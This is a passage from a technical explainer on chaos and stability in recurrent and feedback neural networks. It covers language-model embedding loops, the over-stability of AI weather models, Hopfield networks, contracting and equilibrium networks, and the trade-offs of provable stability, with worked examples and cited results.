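Chaos requires bounded, deterministic behaviour with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Sampled text is not deterministic because the program adds randomness at every token. Greedy decoding is deterministic, but the exponent measures the growth of infinitesimal differences, and choosing a token erases those except at an exact tie. "Sensitive" is therefore more accurate than "chaotic" for an answer that changes after a rounding error.

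A language model can be chaotic in the strict sense if the loop skips choosing a token. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed back the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. Jones kept the prompt fixed and replaced the previous average at every step, so the input did not grow and the loop became an ordinary recurrent network.

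Jones studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, varying the temperature and adding a fixed vector to their internal numbers. The loop switched between repeating text and chaos. In one detailed map for the smallest model, 30% of settings met the test for chaos, and 74% of a random sample of those were still chaotic after 100,000 steps.

The Jacobian of this loop shows where the growth can come from:

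Jacobian of one step = (1/T) · (covariance of the token embeddings) · (Jacobian of the network)

The covariance measures how widely the likely tokens' embeddings spread around their average. With two candidates of probability p and 1 − p, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.01 when one candidate has 99%. Near-ties therefore amplify small differences in this loop, just as they let rounding errors change which token is chosen in ordinary text generation.

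Jones also repeated runs of the smallest model with only the batch layout changed. Even with 64-bit numbers, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. This is good evidence that chaos amplified the rounding errors. But Jones stresses that ordinary sampled generation, where the text keeps growing, is a different system.

Other work uses the word "chaos" more loosely. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) calls language models chaotic because rounding errors grow from layer to layer. But one pass has a fixed number of layers, so the growth can't be averaged over a long run, as the strict definition requires. For a single pass, Farid recommends finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure sensitivity without implying chaos. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies the strict definition to models that write chains of thought, but the definition is hard to test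 there because the text is finite and the state grows with each token.

### Weather models that are too stable

AI weather models feed back numbers instead of tokens. A typical one is a feedforward network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point. These models are less sensitive to small differences in the starting state than the real atmosphere is, even though they have no token choice to remove those differences.

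People often use "butterfly effect" for any sensitivity to small differences, but meteorologists also use it for a limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however small the initial error. In the atmosphere, errors at smaller scales grow faster. Errors within storm clouds grow in hours and then spread to larger weather systems. If an error needs 8 days to grow through the largest scales, 4 days through the next smaller ones, then 2, 1 and so on, these times add up to no more than 16 days, so the forecast fails by then. The tent map has no such limit, since halving its initial error always makes one more step predictable.

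In *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) made tiny changes to the starting state of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The model completely failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of errors, a result that would wrongly suggest better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the changes were as large as the uncertainty in today's measurements, its results roughly agreed with those of physics-based models.

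A larger study followed in 2026. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models against ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each model five times from starting states that differed by 0.1% of the usual measurement uncertainty. In ICON's most detailed version, the variance in wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. They also varied the size of the initial differences to see whether forecasts had a limit:

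| Model | Early growth of tiny differences | Apparent limit of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Fast, in areas of rain | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | Slow | None |
| NeuralGCM on a GPU | Fast, from rounding noise | About 17 days |
| NeuralGCM on an ordinary processor | Slow | None |
| GraphCast on a GPU | Fast, from rounding noise | About 15 days |

FourCastNet's faster growth also disappeared when it ran on an ordinary processor. The growth in these models had no connection to rain, so it came from the computer's arithmetic rather than anything the networks had learned about storms. Measuring only how fast the runs separated would have wrongly suggested that some of these models had a butterfly effect.

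AI weather models can be chaotic without reproducing the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small differences in these models' starting conditions still grow exponentially, but at a rate that does not depend on the size of the difference. They traced this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this explanation by training 12 networks of the same design on a simple model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small. A network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

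The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version showed error growth more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but they emphasise errors in the weather records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on simulated data without such errors, which favours their own explanation.

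Too much stability can therefore improve a single forecast while making its uncertainty look smaller than it is. Forecasters estimate uncertainty by running a model from many slightly different starting states and measuring how far the results spread. If errors double at each step in the real system but grow by a factor of 1.5 in the network, after ten steps the real error has grown 1,024-fold and the spread only 58-fold. The forecasts agree closely because the network is stable, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

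It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Selz and Craig see no sign yet of harm to everyday forecasts, because today's measurement errors are much larger than the tiny differences they tested, but they add that it might matter in rare conditions such as severe storms over continents. Some evidence does point to overconfidence with realistic uncertainties. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bülte and colleagues tried three ways of varying Pangu-Weather's starting state, and that all three underestimated the uncertainty of its forecasts. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) also finds that long AI forecasts drift toward average conditions and spread apart less.

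Newer AI models add random numbers during the forecast and learn in training how widely their results should spread. Chen and colleagues tested four of them with 50 runs each. The spread between runs grew realistically at scales of thousands of kilometres, but the models still did poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales.

Forecasters can check such a model by dividing its spread by its actual error. A ratio below 1 means that the model is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 means that it is too cautious. For forecasts of large-scale averages ten days ahead, *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) reports ratios between 0.62 and 1.42 for three models trained to produce a spread, and between 0.66 and 3.2 for four ordinary AI models whose weights were randomly changed. Adding randomness can therefore make a stable network either overconfident or too cautious, and forecasters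 can tell which only by comparing its spread with past errors.

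## Networks designed to be stable

AI weather models are unintentionally more stable than the atmosphere. Engineers can also design a recurrent network to be stable and prove that it will remain so from every starting state. These proofs are the best evidence against the claim that feedback makes a network unpredictable.

### An energy that can only fall

The physicist John Hopfield, in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), described a recurrent network that stores patterns as attractors. Each neuron is either on or off, and the neurons update one at a time in random order. Hopfield used the values 1 and 0, but the argument is easier to follow with s = 1 for on and s = −1 for off. Neuron i adds up its input,

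h_i = Σ_j w_ij·s_j,

then switches on if h_i is positive and off if it is negative. If h_i is zero, the neuron stays as it is. No neuron connects to itself, and the weights are symmetric, so w_ij = w_ji.

Hopfield assigned an energy to every state of the network:

E = −½·Σ_i Σ_j w_ij·s_i·s_j

When neuron i changes, only the terms containing s_i change, which gives

change in E = −(change in s_i)·h_i

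A neuron always changes in the direction of its input, so the two factors on the right have the same sign and the energy falls. The network can never return to a state it has left, because its energy would have to rise. It has only finitely many states, so it must eventually reach one where no neuron changes.

The same argument limits how many times neurons can change state. Hopfield's rule stores a set of patterns by setting each weight to the number of patterns in which the two neurons it connects agree, minus the number in which they differ. With ten patterns and 100 neurons, the energy must lie between −49,500 and 49,500, and each change of state lowers it by at least 2. The network therefore settles after at most 49,500 changes, whatever its starting state.

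Symmetry matters because the energy depends on the average of w_ij and w_ji, while neuron i responds only to w_ij. Suppose w_12 = 1 and w_21 = −1, so neuron 1 copies neuron 2 and neuron 2 takes the opposite value of neuron 1. If they take turns updating, starting with neuron 2, the state cycles forever through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Even with symmetric weights, the network can cycle if neurons update at the same time. For example, if both weights are 1, (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1) and then (1, −1) again.

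Networks with asymmetric weights can still be stable, although the proof no longer applies to them. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 neurons with random asymmetric weights, and most runs settled into a stable state. Others alternated between two states or wandered among a few similar ones.

Researchers have since applied the energy picture to problems other than memory. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews its use in models of how cells become specialised and how molecules assemble themselves.

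### Settling on a false memory

The proof shows that the network settles, but not which state it settles into. If both weights between two neurons are 1, the starting state (1, −1) leads to (1, 1) if neuron 2 updates first and to (−1, −1) if neuron 1 updates first. Even someone who knows the weights and the starting state exactly cannot predict the outcome without the random order of updates.

Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 neurons and started the network from random states. About 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, which the rule also stores. Another 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When at most five neurons differed from a stored pattern at the start, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time.

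False memories arise because the patterns share the same weights. Hopfield calculated that when 100 neurons store ten patterns, a stored pattern gives each neuron an input of about 50 in the right direction, while the other nine add interference with a typical size of 21. Each neuron then has a 0.9% chance of getting the wrong value, so the chance that all 100 are right is about 40%. With 15 patterns, about half stayed nearly intact and the rest turned into something quite different. In *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated that recall in very large networks fails above about 0.14 patterns per neuron.

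Adding patterns beyond the limit makes every stored pattern irretrievable. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 neurons, none was stable. An overloaded network still settles, since the energy argument holds for any symmetric weights, so checking only whether it settles would not reveal the failure. Hopfield found that capping the size of the weights prevents this failure, because new patterns then gradually replace old ones.

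### Forgetting the starting state

Contraction is a stronger guarantee, because it also makes the destination independent of the start. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call a network contracting if any two trajectories that receive the same inputs satisfy

distance after t steps ≤ K·α^t·(distance at the start)

for some fixed K and some α below 1. The constant K allows differences to grow at first, as long as they shrink later.

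With K = 1 and α = 0.9, two starting states that are 1 apart will be within 0.00003 of each other after 100 steps, so a single test run shows where every starting state leads under that sequence of inputs. If the input is constant, the network has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting state. Errors also stay bounded. If each step adds an error of at most 0.001, the total never exceeds 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, because at that size each step removes as much error as it adds.

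Checking that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian indicate shrinking at every state does not, in general, prove that a network is contracting. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) point out in *RNNs of RNNs* that several machine learning papers wrongly relied on this test. For example, suppose the Jacobian alternates between a matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and one with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Each has a spectral radius of 0.5, but together they enlarge some disturbances about 4.5-fold every two steps.

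A safe test looks at how much the weights can stretch any difference in a single step. Consider the network

x(t+1) = tanh(W·x(t) + u(t))

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the network is contracting if W shortens every vector by at least some fixed percentage. Herbert Jaeger used this condition in 2001 for echo state networks, whose recurrent weights keep their random initial values while training adjusts only the output layer. A large Gaussian weight matrix with coupling strength g can stretch a vector by a factor of about 2g, so the condition guarantees contraction only when g is below 0.5, even though the silent state remains stable up to g = 1.

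### Building the guarantee into the weights

An equilibrium network takes its answer from a fixed point:

z = σ(W·z + U·x + b)

Here x is the input, z is the state and σ is the activation function. Without further conditions, such a point may not exist or there may be several. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee exactly one by writing the weights as

W = (1 − m)·I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

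where m is a positive number called the margin, and training can choose any matrices A and B.

For a single neuron, this formula allows any weight below 1, even −3. With a ReLU and an input of 1, the fixed point is z = ReLU(1 − 3z) = 0.25. Repeating the update from 0 never reaches it, giving 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Moving only a fifth of the way to the updated value at each step gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, which approaches 0.25. The guarantee therefore requires both the right weights and a suitable solver. When Winston and Kolter used a standard solver instead of their own, training diverged within a few epochs even when the weights followed the formula. With their solver, a network of about a million parameters correctly classified 89.0% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set.

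Revay and colleagues' recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, solves an equation of this kind at every time step and also carries a state from one step to the next. To make it contracting, the program stores an unrestricted matrix X and calculates

H = XᵀX + εI,

where ε is a small positive number. H is always positive definite, the matrix equivalent of a positive number, and further formulas turn it into weights that satisfy the contraction condition. Gradient descent can therefore change X freely without ever producing a network that is not contracting. Parcae's exponential formula uses the same idea but constrains only the linear part of its loop.

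RENs also let the designer limit sensitivity, the size of a change in the output relative to the change in the input that caused it. Revay and colleagues trained RENs to predict the vibrations of an F-16 fighter jet as a device shook its wing on the ground:

| Guaranteed limit on sensitivity | Highest sensitivity found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
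| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None set | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The REN in the last row is still contracting, and RENs with loose limits on sensitivity were slightly more accurate than an LSTM of similar size. Contraction itself therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task, but a tight limit nearly doubled the error. An ordinary recurrent network was typically about ten times as sensitive as a REN.

### When rounding removes the proof

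These guarantees apply to exact weights, but engineers often round weights to a few bits so that a network fits on cheap hardware. Suppose a neuron follows z = ReLU(0.9·z + 0.1), which has a fixed point at 1. Rounding 0.9 to 1 gives z = ReLU(z + 0.1), which has no solution, so the state grows forever.

Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, proved that a monotone equilibrium network keeps its guarantee if the rounding error in W, measured by the most it can stretch any vector, is smaller than the margin m. They tested a network with 100 neurons and a margin of 0.227 on handwritten digits:

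| Bits per weight | Rounding error divided by margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.36 | Did not converge |
| 4 | 2.66 | Did not converge |
| 5 | 1.25 | Converged in about 1,730 steps |
| 8 | 0.15 | Converged in about 450 steps |

The unrounded network took 424 steps. The 5-bit version converged even though it failed the test, because the test is based on the worst case, where rounding reduces the margin as much as possible. Training with rounded weights from the start produced a 4-bit network that kept a margin of only 0.006 and scored 96.78%, compared with 98.22% for the original. Li and colleagues do not cover RENs, and whether the guarantees for RENs hold after rounding is still an open question.

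### Assembling stable parts

Kozachkov and colleagues asked how to connect contracting networks without losing contraction, since two stable systems can become unstable together. Consider two units that each decay on their own and excite each other:

dx/dt = −x + 2y, dy/dt = −y + 2x

If x and y start equal, both grow exponentially. Changing the last term to −2x makes the feedback negative. The squared distance from zero then changes at the rate

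2x·(−x + 2y) + 2y·(−y − 2x) = −2·(x² + y²)

When the connections between two units are equal in strength and opposite in sign, the cross terms cancel, so the pair's activity decays as fast as each unit's would alone, however strong the connections are. Kozachkov and colleagues generalise this rule to whole networks, with each return connection cancelling the effect of the forward one. Excitatory and inhibitory cells in the cortex also form a loop with one positive and one negative connection, but the excitatory cells there would be unstable on their own.

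The proof holds in continuous time, but a program that advances the two units in steps of 0.5 would make their oscillations grow. Any step below 0.4 keeps them stable.

The group built networks from many small contracting modules with random weights and trained only the input layer, the output layer and the connections between modules. The networks read images one pixel at a time. On handwritten digits with the pixel order scrambled, the best network scored 96.94%, compared with a published 92.7% for an LSTM with about half as many parameters. When the group removed the constraint on the connections in a similar network, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 47.0%. On small photographs, the best contracting network scored 65.72%, far below the 91.13% of S4, a sequence model with about 60 times as many parameters.

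### The price of contraction

A network that forgets its starting state also forgets old inputs, because each input affects the future only through the state. If differences shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, an input 100 steps old keeps a weight of about 0.00003. A factor closer to 1 preserves the input for longer but also preserves errors:

| Factor per step | Weight of an input 100 steps old | Most that errors of 0.001 per step can add up to |
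|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1 |

In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) define a recurrent model as stable if every step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, where λ is below 1. Such a model gradually forgets its earlier states, and they used this to prove that a feedforward network can replace any stable recurrent model. The replacement starts from a state of zero and reads only the latest k inputs.

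Suppose one input can shift the state by at most 1. The state can then never be larger than 1/(1 − λ), so this is the largest error that starting from zero can introduce. After k steps, the error has shrunk to at most

λ^k/(1 − λ)

For λ = 0.9, reading the latest 66 inputs keeps the error below 0.01. For λ = 0.99, this takes 917 inputs.

The main theorem extends the result to training, where small differences between the two models' gradients might accumulate. Miller and Hardt proved that these differences do not accumulate if training keeps the model stable and the learning rate at update t is proportional to 1/t. With enough inputs, the two trained models then make predictions as close as we like, and the number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

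They also trained ordinary recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs on four tasks, then retrained them with a stability constraint:

| Task and measure | RNN, unconstrained | RNN, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel requests (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
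| Predicting characters (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Constraining the networks to be provably stable barely hurt the RNNs' performance, but it made the LSTMs clearly worse at predicting text. Miller and Hardt argue that this gap is misleading because their constraint on LSTMs was stricter than necessary. When they gave the unconstrained LSTMs real text and searched for states that would move apart, the differences still shrank over about 80 to 100 steps. This suggests that the unconstrained LSTMs were stable in practice, but a search on real text cannot guarantee that they would be stable on other inputs.

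Miller and Hardt conjecture that a feedforward network can approximate any recurrent network trained in practice. Other results from the time support this for everyday language tasks. *When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent* (Miller, 2018) cites a feedforward language model that read only 25 words at a time and beat a large LSTM on a benchmark meant to reward long memory. The conjecture is less convincing for tasks that need lasting memory, which these benchmarks hardly test. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) notes that such approximations become inaccurate when the recurrent network oscillates or is unstable. The theorem also does not cover the looped transformer blocks that Buehlmaier tested, because a single pass through them could enlarge a difference.

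### Tasks that contraction rules out

Some tasks require a network to store information indefinitely, which contraction prevents. A neuron with two attractors can store whether it received a positive or a negative pulse for an unlimited time. In a contracting network, the states that follow the two pulses must approach each other, because the input is the same after both pulses. Such a network can still hold the information for 1,000 steps if its contraction factor is close enough to 1.

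Contraction also rules out chaos. Mikhaeil and colleagues add that some later designs, which use coupled oscillators to allow richer behaviour while keeping gradients bounded, cannot produce chaos either. This limits a network that has to imitate a chaotic system such as the weather, although learning chaos makes gradients explode. With constant input, a contracting network would eventually forecast the same weather every day, but it could still track a chaotic system if it kept receiving measurements.

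A network with an energy function avoids part of this loss. A Hopfield network always settles and can still hold one of many patterns indefinitely, but its end state depends on where it starts. Its symmetric weights also prevent it from moving through a repeating sequence. Hopfield added asymmetric terms to make the network step from one stored pattern to the next, but could not produce sequences longer than four patterns.

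Whether a network can be contracting therefore depends on what its feedback is for. A contracting network can still use feedback to refine an answer, filter noise or combine recent inputs. But a network that has to keep a decision after the input has gone needs more than one stable state, so its behavior depends on its history.

### Stable but wrong

A stability proof also does not show that the network's answer is right. This matters for an observer, a program that estimates a machine's hidden state from measurements. Revay and colleagues require an observer to be contracting, and they separately require that once its estimate is exactly right, its next estimate is right too.

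Suppose a tank's temperature follows x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 1, so it settles at 10 degrees, and a sensor reports it as y(t). We could estimate the temperature with

estimate(t+1) = 0.5·estimate(t) + 0.4·y(t) + 1

A correct estimate stays correct, and any error halves at each step. If a designer forgets the final 1, the difference between two copies of the observer still halves at each step, so the proof of contraction remains valid, but every copy settles at 8 degrees instead of the correct value.

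A REN is contracting by construction, but it has to learn to meet the second condition from examples, so it will meet it only approximately. Contraction limits the resulting error. If a rule adds at most 1 degree of error at each step and halves the error already there, the total error can't end up above 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 degrees, which is the error in the tank.
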